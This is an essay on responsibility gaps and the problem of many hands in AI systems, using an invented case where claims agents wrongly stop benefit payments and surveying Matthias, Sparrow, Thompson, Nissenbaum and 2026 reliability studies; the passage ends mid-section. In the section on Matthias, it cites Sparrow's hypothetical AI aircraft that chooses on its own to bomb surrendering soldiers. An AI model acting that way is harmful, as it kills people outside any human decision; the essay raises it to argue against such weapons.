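# Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands in distributed AI systems

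## What responsibility requires, and what counts as a gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the idea in 2004, writing about machines that learn and so come to behave in ways their makers could not foresee. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the problem of many hands in 1980, describing outcomes to which so many people contribute that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible. Both problems arise in present-day AI systems, which learn from data and are often built and run by several companies. Philosophers disagree about how common responsibility gaps are, and some deny that they exist.

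In an invented case, a public benefits office pays housing support to people on low incomes and checks their claims with a product bought from a software firm. The software firm is the integrator, which built the product on a general-purpose model trained by another company, the developer. The office is the deployer because it puts the product to use. The product uses several AI agents to process claims. These are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools, without approval of each step. One of them asks an agent belonging to a separate data firm what each claimant earns. The claims agents have learned from past cases to treat the data firm's figures as final. Then the data firm's agent starts to fill in missing payslips with estimates. It labels them as estimates, but the claims agents do not pass the label on. They conclude that several hundred people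 earn too much and draft letters stopping their payments. One employee at the office reviews and approves the letters. The estimates were wrong, and all of these people were entitled to their payments.

The case is realistic. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have paid for AI technology that analyses food-benefit cases and flags possible problems, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The Kansas labor department now adjudicates some claims automatically and leaves those that need human judgment to its staff, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

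### What the claimants might be asking

A claimant who asks who is responsible may be asking any of several questions. One is who is culpable, meaning who deserves blame for the wrong because of what they intended, knew or could control. If a manager at the integrator had seen estimates being mistaken for payslips during testing and shipped the product anyway, that manager would be culpable.

Answerability requires less. Even if nobody at the office deserves blame, the office owes her an explanation of why the money stopped, and a justification if it has one. Reading out the system's log would not be enough, because a bystander could do that. She wants to hear why the office thought this was a reasonable way to decide claims.

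Liability is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty, and it does not always require fault. A court might order the office to make the missed payments without finding that anyone had been careless. Active responsibility is the duty, before any harm occurs, to see that a system does not cause it. Here it would have meant testing how the claims agents handled the data firm's answers, and asking before the purchase whether anyone had tested this.

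All of these go beyond having played a part in what happened. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the difference with a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would blame her unless she had dropped the tube on purpose.

### The conditions for blame, and the excuses

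Lists of the conditions for blame differ in detail and overlap a good deal. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three that most accounts share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the philosophical debate, cites a list that starts further back, with the capacity to form intentions and to tell right from wrong. Taken together they come to four conditions:

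- agency, the capacity just described;
- causal contribution to the outcome;
- knowledge, which a person satisfies if she knew what might happen or if others could have expected her to know;
- control, which she satisfies if she could have influenced or avoided what happened.

The software cannot currently be held responsible because it does not meet the agency condition. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blaming something is pointless if it cannot feel others' reactions, physically or mentally, and that present AI systems cannot. The claimants must therefore look to the people and companies, each of whom has a response to the claim.

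The developer pleads ignorance because it trained a general-purpose model, sold access to it widely, and had never heard of this benefits office. The integrator says it lacked control, because its product passed its tests and the data firm later changed its own agent without telling anybody. The data firm disputes that it contributed to the harm, because it marked the estimates and someone else's software dropped the mark. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes a more general version of the data firm's argument. No party manufactures the combination of agents, so a harm can result from how the components interact without being attributable to any one of them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers.

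The office says that it bought a commercial product whose workings it could not inspect. The reviewer can plead lack of both knowledge and control, because the screen showed that an outside source had confirmed each income, and there were several hundred letters in the queue. People with far more authority have been in a similar position. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes American judges who used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Offices also can't count on having more reviewers. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

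These excuses are not equally good. The data firm has a weak case for denying causation, because the letters would never have gone out without its estimates. It can more plausibly say that it could not have known how others would use them. But ignorance excuses only those who had no duty to know. A driver who runs a red light cannot escape blame by saying that she never learned the rule. The same objection applies to the office. Nobody there could have predicted this error in this month, but wrongly stopped payments are the most obvious way for a claims system to fail. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues similarly that anyone can foresee the kind of accident a self-driving car might have, even though no one can foresee the particular accident. The chapter also rejects the control condition outright, arguing that someone who knowingly takes a risk stays responsible for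 the result even after losing control of events.

So whether the case contains a gap depends on the details. A gap is most plausible if the integrator tested as carefully as firms in its trade do, the office asked what a competent buyer would ask, and the reviewer worked as well as anyone could at that pace. Then several hundred people have been wronged, and everybody involved has a decent excuse.

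### Four gaps

Most writers since Matthias have had that situation in mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that it is only one of at least four problems. They say the problems have different causes but are connected, so dealing with one often means attending to the others.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
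| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the wrong, given what people intended, knew or could control | Every party has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The reviewer cannot tell a claimant why the system judged her income too high |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | The head of the office cannot explain the decisions to a legislative committee, because the integrator keeps the workings secret |
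| Active responsibility | Awareness of the duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Each company tests its own part and none regards the link between the agents as its job |

They think the culpability gap matters mainly because of incentives. The more often people can legitimately escape blame, the less reason they have to take care, and the less likely victims are to receive compensation. Moral accountability covers more ordinary exchanges. In their example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system cannot explain the diagnosis to the patient, which is a loss even if nobody has done anything wrong.

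Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a stricter definition of public accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An official must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Benefits offices show how this can fail. Caseworkers used to meet claimants and had a good deal of discretion. Digital systems moved much of that discretion to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data, many of whom work for private companies that do not answer to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors for US states who could not or would not explain mistakes in the states' welfare systems. A large bureaucracy can produce the same gap with quite simple software, without machine learning.

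The gap in active responsibility is the one they think earlier writers missed, and it comes in two forms. Some people do not see that they have a duty at all, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern. Others know their duty but cannot carry it out because they lack the training or the strength to resist pressure. In American food benefits, some of that pressure is financial. Blake reports that most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will eventually have to pay up to 15 percent of the cost of benefits themselves, and quotes a warning that states could save money through stricter checks that also shut out people who qualify. A manager under this pressure may well look harder for overpayments than for people the system has wrongly cut off.

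Da Silva objects to giving all four one name, because a remedy for one can leave another untouched. If the integrator published its system's workings, the head of the office could answer to the committee, but there would still be no one to blame. The objection seems right about the word "gap". But the list is still useful to anyone who runs or regulates such an office, because it separates failures that need different remedies, and an office could have the last three even when a culprit is easy to find.

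### A gap or bad luck

Many harms have no culprit and leave no responsibility gap. Da Silva's example is a storm that destroys a house after everyone has done everything reasonable to limit the damage. The owner may want someone to hold responsible, but all sides in the debate agree that expecting this would be unreasonable. Similarly, if lightning had wiped the office's payment records, the claimants would have lost the same money through bad luck.

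Why is the actual case different? Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who works on autonomous weapons, offered an answer in 2019 that Da Silva thinks is plausibly the first full definition of a responsibility gap. On Himmelreich's account there is a gap if and only if all of the following hold:

1. a "merely minimal agent" does something;
2. no one is responsible for it;
3. had a human person done it, that person would be responsible.

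A merely minimal agent can form something like beliefs, make decisions and act, but cannot bear moral responsibility. Lightning does not qualify because it is not an agent of any kind. The claims agents arguably do, since they took in information and drew a conclusion. A human caseworker who stopped several hundred payments based on figures marked as estimates would have been open to serious blame.

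Anyone who applies the definition has to decide how much the human in the comparison knows, and that decision can determine whether there is a gap. A caseworker who had seen only the reviewer's screen, where the incomes appeared confirmed, would have had the same excuse as the reviewer. Under the definition, there is a gap only if the imagined human has the information that the software had, including the mark that it dropped.

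It also requires that no one be responsible, which is a demanding condition for a real organisation to meet. Da Silva prefers a looser view, on which a gap is a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that the leading theories let us assign and the amount that someone should bear according to robust intuitions. Suppose the integrator deserves some blame for a thin test plan and the reviewer a little for haste. On Himmelreich's account, there is no gap if either of them counts as responsible for stopping the payments. There may still be a gap on Da Silva's view, because their shares of blame can fall well short of what the wrong seems to call for.

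The choice of definition also affects whether real disasters count as gaps. In March 1987 a ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, capsized off the Belgian coast and nearly two hundred people died. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts penalised no one to a degree that seemed appropriate. Da Silva calls this a prominent example of a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that it is one, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what, and how far. The disagreement is about the definition rather than the facts. The chapter reserves "gap" for cases where no responsible person exists, and treats cases where nobody can identify the culprit as a different problem, as when a stranger has left chewing gum on the pavement.

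The mismatch view fits the way people react to such events, but it makes a gap depend on a judgement about how much responsibility a harm calls for, and there is no agreed scale for that. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on parties such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls the current concept defective and divides it in two, one part for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and the other for cases where the wrong party has control.

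It is safest to call a harm blameless when people already agree on what reasonable care required. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions, and the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have argued that society can accept some AI accidents in the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Until someone does, neither the benefits office nor its claimants can easily show whether the claimants were merely unlucky or someone failed to take reasonable care.

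Institutions usually correct a failure by finding someone who must answer for it. What happens if they can find no one?

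## Why designers and operators lose control of learning systems

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that machines that learn will sometimes do things for which no one is responsible. With ordinary machines, somebody usually is responsible. On his account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires them to know the relevant facts, decide freely and have other options. The maker of a machine has this control first and passes it to the operator through the operating manual. The manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict the results of her choices, and she accepts responsibility for them by switching the machine on. If the machine departs from the manual, it is defective and the maker is responsible instead.

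Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Everybody knows how candles behave, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias also allows for cases where no one is to blame. A NASA technician steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, may well lose it in a hole. Society treats this as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes or insurance.

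### How makers lose control

In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction. Anyone with the code can check what it does, and any error is the programmer's. Matthias describes a series of techniques that each take away some of the programmer's control.

The programmer of a symbolic system, such as one that diagnoses engine faults, loses only a little control. She writes facts and rules, and the software searches for conclusions that follow from them. She may not know in what order it will search, but she can read and correct any rule. A neural network has no such rules. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs match the examples, and whatever the network has learned is spread across all the weights. Its developer has to run test cases to find out what it does, and has no list of what it failed to learn.

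A neural network that stops learning after training at least stays as it was when its designer tested it. With reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, the learning can continue while the system is in use, so test results go out of date. Such a system also has to make mistakes, because it finds better actions by trying ones that may turn out worse. Designers have even less control in genetic programming, where software generates many candidate programs and recombines the most successful ones into a program that no person wrote. An autonomous agent acts where its designer cannot see it, so she may hear of a fault long after it has done damage. Matthias argues that a machine's surroundings influence it more as its designer's influence shrinks.

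One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, elevators that learn can start waiting there when idle, then stop once the visitors have gone. Suppose one of these elevators leaves an executive standing for half an hour, and she misses a meeting worth a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at their minimum. But the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the company responsible.

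Matthias's cancer classifier is a neural network that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would therefore report cancer more often in healthy people, who may suffer badly from the mistake. Matthias thinks the programmer has done the best anyone could and is not responsible for these errors, provided the system's limits are known beforehand. An expert could check each diagnosis, which would solve the problem, but a clinic with an expert would not need the system.

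### The argument and its premises

The argument can be set out like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has that control as long as the machine works as the manual describes. If it doesn't, the fault lies with the maker.
3. A machine that learns changes in response to its surroundings, so its maker cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, and no manual can tell the operator.
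4. Such a machine will make some errors even if its maker designed it properly.
5. People often cannot supervise it closely enough to catch the errors, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them, or operates where there is no expert.
6. Therefore, for some of the harm that such machines do, nobody is responsible.

Matthias adds that society cannot give these machines up, because simpler programs that people could check cannot do the same work.

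This is not yet a responsibility gap. Nobody is responsible for the loss of the vehicle on Mars either, and Matthias sees no injustice in that. He says little about why someone should be responsible for the elevator or the clinic but not for the vehicle, apart from pointing out how much damage the errors can do.

Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken his argument further. In one, he grants that the elevator company might be responsible for selling this type of elevator if the manual did not properly advertise its dangers, though he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer type to sell. In the other, about the cancer classifier, he says that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. So in both examples, people knew there would be errors when they decided, before the harm occurred, what to tell buyers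 or whether to use the machine. Most replies to Matthias start from those decisions.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they could not control what it learned later. Blaming the officer who sent it would be unfair if it chose its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be responsible for them. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

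Sparrow's argument requires machines that choose in a much fuller sense than an elevator does. He concedes that a merely unpredictable weapon is like long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, but the officer who orders them fired accepts that risk and is responsible for the people they kill. The elevator company's only excuse is that it could not predict what the elevator would do, which is a poor excuse by Sparrow's reasoning.

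### Foreseeing an error or an error rate

Matthias's third premise excuses a maker if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular error, but usually not if it requires foreseeing only that errors will occur at some rate. Matthias considers the second standard in another footnote and dismisses it. He says that even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible.

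Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, takes the opposite view. If a system has a known rate of false positives, harm from false positives within that rate counts as foreseen, even though nobody wanted it. Suppose the cancer classifier reports cancer in 5 percent of healthy patients (an invented figure). A clinic that tests a thousand healthy people should expect about fifty false alarms. Nobody can predict which patients will get them, but knowing the rate is enough for the clinic to reduce the harm by arranging second tests, telling patients that a first result is provisional, or deciding that fifty is too many and not buying the system.

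Porter is right about this, because responsibility does not normally require a guarantee. A driver who speeds past a school every morning cannot predict whether he will hit a child, or which one, but people would still blame him if he did. The classifier is also an awkward example for Matthias, because its designers understood its errors well enough to exchange one kind for another.

People who accept a known rate of false alarms have to justify it, but they may be able to. Fifty false alarms may be reasonable if the system finds cancers in a region without a pathologist.

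A rate measured in testing also holds only under similar conditions. One of Porter's examples is a care-home robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to each one's preferences. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists. Its makers could have measured injuries over thousands of lifts without encountering that combination. Porter accepts that in such cases people may have taken proper care and still have lacked both the knowledge and the control that blame normally requires.

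Whether an injury was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Nobody could have foreseen that a lawnmower would affect the robot's grip, but anyone could have foreseen that a lifting robot might pull too hard. Any harm can be described so narrowly that everybody is excused, or so broadly ("something may go wrong") that nobody is. A sensible test is whether the description would have given a careful person something to do. "It may pull too hard" meets this test because an engineer can limit the force whatever the cause. So does "it may stop payments to people who are entitled to them", because the benefits office could have waited for claimants to reply before it stopped any money, without knowing anything about estimates and payslips.

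### Going back to an earlier decision

Some harms will count as unforeseeable even by that test, but people can still be responsible for them if they are responsible for their own lack of control. A drunk driver who hits a child may have been unable to brake in time, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows responsibility back to a time when the person still had knowledge and control.

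Porter extends this idea to autonomous systems by treating their use as delegation. The engineers who build a self-driving car, the regulators who approve it and the owner who tells it where to go all take part in handing over the driving. Delegating involves giving up control, so they cannot use the loss of control as an excuse. The harm is attributable to all of them, in the sense that others may fairly ask them to justify it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if they were careful but their purpose was not important enough to justify the risk. In the benefits case, the office and the integrator would have to explain why they handed these decisions to software, and saving some staff time might not justify risking people's ability to pay rent.

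Tracing assigns blame easily in the drunk driver's case because driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. But if the earlier decision was reasonable given what people knew, such as installing a well-tested elevator, tracing leads back to a decision that deserves no blame. This still has some value, because the injured person then knows whom to ask for reasons.

One could also deny that the machine's behaviour comes between people and the harm, and say that people caused the harm unintentionally, using a machine. If a woman throws open a door and breaks the nose of someone behind it, we say that she broke his nose, not that the door did, even though she didn't mean to. In the same way, the benefits office stopped several hundred payments by mistake. This is a good answer to the claim that the software's "decision" means no person stopped the payments. It doesn't tell us whether to blame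 the office, though, because unintentional actions can be careless or innocent. That again depends on what people could foresee. The woman should have opened the door more slowly if she could have expected someone to be behind it.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who deny that there are responsibility gaps, proposed in 2023 to speak of control gaps instead. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) redefines the term. An agent has a control gap if and only if its actual power over what it causes is less than the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Present machines lack this ability, but their makers can build them to behave as if they had it. On this definition, a machine has a control gap if it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable for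 a machine of its type.

On this account, the benefits system had a control gap before any letter went out, and would have had one even if every estimate had been correct. The people who build, maintain and regulate a system have a duty to close such gaps. They can give its operators enough understanding and power to change its decisions, add technical barriers that prevent or limit damage, or restrict where it can operate. If they neglect this duty and the system harms someone, they are indirectly to blame.

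Part of the case for the new term is an argument that the old one makes no sense. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame was never fitting and there was no gap. The argument is valid, but it relies on a strict sense of "fitting". A claimant who says that someone ought to be responsible for her lost rent may not mean that there is a reason to blame a particular person. She may be making the coherent complaint that the office and its suppliers arranged things so that there would be no such person.

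Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject Himmelreich's test of whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. They say a young child is a better comparison for a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons, and nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when a young child does damage. This seems fair to say of the machine itself, but adults usually have to answer for how they supervised the child, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say much the same about a machine's makers.

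Their proposal has a practical advantage, because a regulator can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. But it also needs a standard of acceptable risk, and for many uses of AI nobody has set one. Some critics took the proposal to mean that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be higher, and that how much higher depends on the context. Without a specific threshold, this reply doesn't help an office that has to decide this year whether to buy an AI system.

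### AI agents in 2026

Matthias relied most heavily on machines that learn while in use. Many language models now in service do not, because their developers fix the weights before release. The developer can therefore test the same model that it sells, which the elevator company could not do. But everything around the model still changes, including the instructions and documents it receives, the tools it can use and the messages that other agents send it. Developers also still depend on testing to find out what a network will do, and agents still act where their developers cannot observe them.

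Even a fixed model may act differently when given the same task again. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted each task five times. 165 of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that includes finding facts on the web and working with files. Another 26 were airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and earlier researchers had checked these for errors. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the calculations and the load on the servers.

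The researchers measured consistency by taking the proportion *p* of attempts at each task that succeeded, calculating (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the result over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, because both outcomes are perfectly repeatable. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a problem. Many agents also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although most handled technical faults well, such as a tool failing to respond. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

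The study also bears on the dispute about error rates, because Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task. They measured calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds, and discrimination, which is whether it is more confident about the tasks it got right than about the ones it got wrong. An agent that always reports 80 percent confidence and succeeds 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify the failures. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

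This suggests that people who use agents are getting better information about how often the agents fail than about which results are wrong, at least on open-ended work. If that is also true of benefit claims, an office could know roughly how many of its several hundred letters were mistaken but have little idea which ones. Matthias would accept that as an excuse, but Porter would count the mistakes as foreseen and expect the office to justify sending the letters anyway. The kind of error would also be unsurprising, since wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the customer-service tests.

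The results are limited because the researchers used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and tested agents one at a time, while the benefits case involves agents from different companies. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also already have successors that may do better.

Matthias's point about surroundings applies most clearly to agents that depend on one another. Before the sale, the integrator could have measured how often its claims agents misjudged an income when the data firm was sending figures from real payslips. That test would not have shown how the agents would handle estimates. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests after deployment because databases, data formats and tools all change. The integrator could have foreseen that a supplier would eventually change something, and it could have repeated the test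 every month. But only the data firm knew when it had changed its agent, and a monthly test could still have come after the letters had gone out.

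## How responsibility is lost among many contributors

The data firm knew that it had started sending estimates, and the integrator could have found out how its agents would treat them, but nobody knew both things. Governments divided knowledge and authority in this way before they used software. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands among the officials of modern states. People usually respond to it by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he looks instead at what each person did.

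Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who announce that they "take responsibility" for a failure usually suffer few consequences, and that the announcement often cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes. If the head of the benefits office apologised on television and kept her job, the claimants would still not know why the label on the estimates disappeared.

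Blaming the whole organisation treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. Individuals still bear many of the consequences and have to carry out any reforms. Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, but he does object to holding only organisations responsible, because incentives work poorly unless they are tied to things that particular people could have done differently.

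### Three excuses

In Thompson's account, a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her action or omission was a cause of it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) goes through the excuses officials make on each point and rejects many of them.

The reviewer at the benefits office might say that if she hadn't approved the letters, a colleague would have. This may well be true, because people in organisations can often do one another's jobs. But if it excuses her, it also excuses the colleague and anyone else who could have done her job, so no one would be responsible. Thompson therefore modifies the usual test, which is whether the outcome would have happened without her. He counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce it. Suppose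 two reviewers approve the same letter and either approval is enough to send it. Neither approval is necessary, but each would be if the other reviewer were off sick, so both count as causes.

This test doesn't determine how much blame each person deserves. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, he may still be one of the spill's most important causes.

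Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Like Porter, he thinks people can be responsible for a mistake even if they did not foresee that particular mistake. For example, an oil executive should allow for the risk that a drilling team with strong incentives to finish quickly will cut corners on safety.

Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a sea captain in a storm must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and others can judge his decision against the alternatives he had. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. Similarly, the benefits reviewer may have been unable to shorten her queue but able to tell her manager that she could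 not check several hundred letters properly.

Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. After a financial crisis or a massive oil spill, investigators could give everyone exactly the blame they deserve and find that the total still falls well short of the harm. This is close to what Da Silva means by a responsibility gap.

### Overseers for the organisation

In his later work, Thompson proposes to deal with this shortfall by making specific people responsible for how an organisation works. Investigators would first separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organisation, or whoever has authority over it, would then appoint overseers who must monitor its structure and make or recommend changes. If the same defect caused another disaster, it would be clear whose job it was to fix it.

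Thompson uses the official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 to show what goes wrong when investigators do not judge individuals. The commission declined to do so in its 567-page report, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". One of its main findings was a "failure of imagination". The commission also wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson complains that nobody could tell from this which jobs needed redesigning. He thinks better of the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 workers. Its members were mostly independent experts, and they traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

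Overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and to know the organisation in detail. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people often learn how an organisation works from friends inside it. He also admits that his solution to the problem of many hands involves adding more people, though with better defined duties.

The proposal suits an organisation with someone in charge of the whole. An overseer at the benefits office could slow the review of letters, but she could not inspect the integrator's software or make the data firm announce its changes. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this difficulty about automated cars, which are often made by scattered networks of firms with no clear hierarchy. The office could use contracts to require inspection access and notice of changes, but only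 from the companies it deals with directly.

### When only the collective is responsible

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors gave a stricter definition in a 2015 book. As quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say that the problem of many hands occurs when both of these are true:

1. the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome;
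2. none of the individuals can reasonably be held morally responsible for it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987, seems to fit. The ferry had left port with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and the captain had no indicator on the bridge to show whether they were shut. But according to Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, the courts could not identify any individual, on the ship or in the company, who was seriously enough at fault. He says such cases leave a deficit in the moral "accounting books".

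The ferry disaster does not fit these conditions exactly, however. The crewman was responsible for sleeping through his duty, and someone in the company was responsible for the lack of an indicator, so the second condition holds only if "responsible for it" means responsible for the whole disaster. Thompson's account describes the ferry better, because under it several people can be at fault without their combined faults amounting to responsibility for nearly two hundred deaths.

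The first condition is harder to apply to AI because it requires a collective that can be responsible. A ferry company is plainly an organised group, but the developer, the integrator and the data firm are separate businesses and the office is a public body. They may share no aim beyond getting paid or getting claims processed. Van de Poel and colleagues allow for this with "occasional collections", whose members have no collective aim, but others can reasonably expect them to organise themselves to prevent a harm or do some good. Their case study is a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations, the Ministry of Agriculture and the European Community.

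By this standard, the integrator and the data firm probably form a collective. Their systems exchange data every day, so it is reasonable to expect them to agree on how to announce changes. It is much less reasonable to expect this of a developer that has never heard of the office. A firm can therefore contribute to a harm without belonging to the group that should have prevented it.

Van de Poel and colleagues also distinguish five senses of responsibility, and a separate problem of many hands for each. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the letters, even though somebody had a duty to prevent them. They recommend that the people concerned help design a fair procedure for sharing out such duties. The reviewer doubts that this will always work, because people with different moral theories may also disagree about what is fair.

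### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software. She held that people deserve blame when they cause harm through a faulty action, and are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies each barrier to machine learning.

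When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to find out who caused a failure. In Nissenbaum's original account, companies make software without putting any one person in charge of every decision, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, select a model and monitor it in use. Many of them start from a model trained by another company, which also had many contributors. Cooper and colleagues note that the number of contributors may have no definite limit.

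Calling an error a "bug" makes it hard to say that anyone was at fault, because programmers have long treated bugs as a natural hazard of large systems. This excuse is more plausible in machine learning, where some errors are unavoidable. If a system for detecting skin cancer is right 94 percent of the time, its developers can say they expected the other 6 percent of its results to be wrong. If it does much worse in use, they can call that a bug too, although the cause may have been careless testing.

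Blaming the computer directs attention to something that cannot be held responsible. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that engineers can use a guaranteed error rate, such as 6 percent, in the same way, by pointing out that the system is performing as specified. But people decided that this rate was acceptable. Engineers can also switch between the two excuses. If a patient won't accept a bug as the explanation for her missed cancer, they can tell her it was within the expected error rate.

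Ownership without liability means companies keep the rights to their software while refusing to pay for the harm it does. They cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors and put disclaimers in their terms of service.

These barriers depend partly on what people are willing to accept. When researchers found that machine-learning systems treated some groups unfairly, many developed training methods to correct this instead of calling it an unavoidable property of biased data. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that a professional community can stop accepting an excuse. They also describe tracing harm through many contributors as a technical challenge that people can meet. That is plausible inside one company, where a manager can order the records kept, but more doubtful when the evidence belongs to several companies that have reasons not to share it.

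### Who knows and controls what in an AI supply chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many companies are involved. The researchers started from 36 major model providers and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs published between November 2022 and October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. The resulting map has about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appeared only once or twice.

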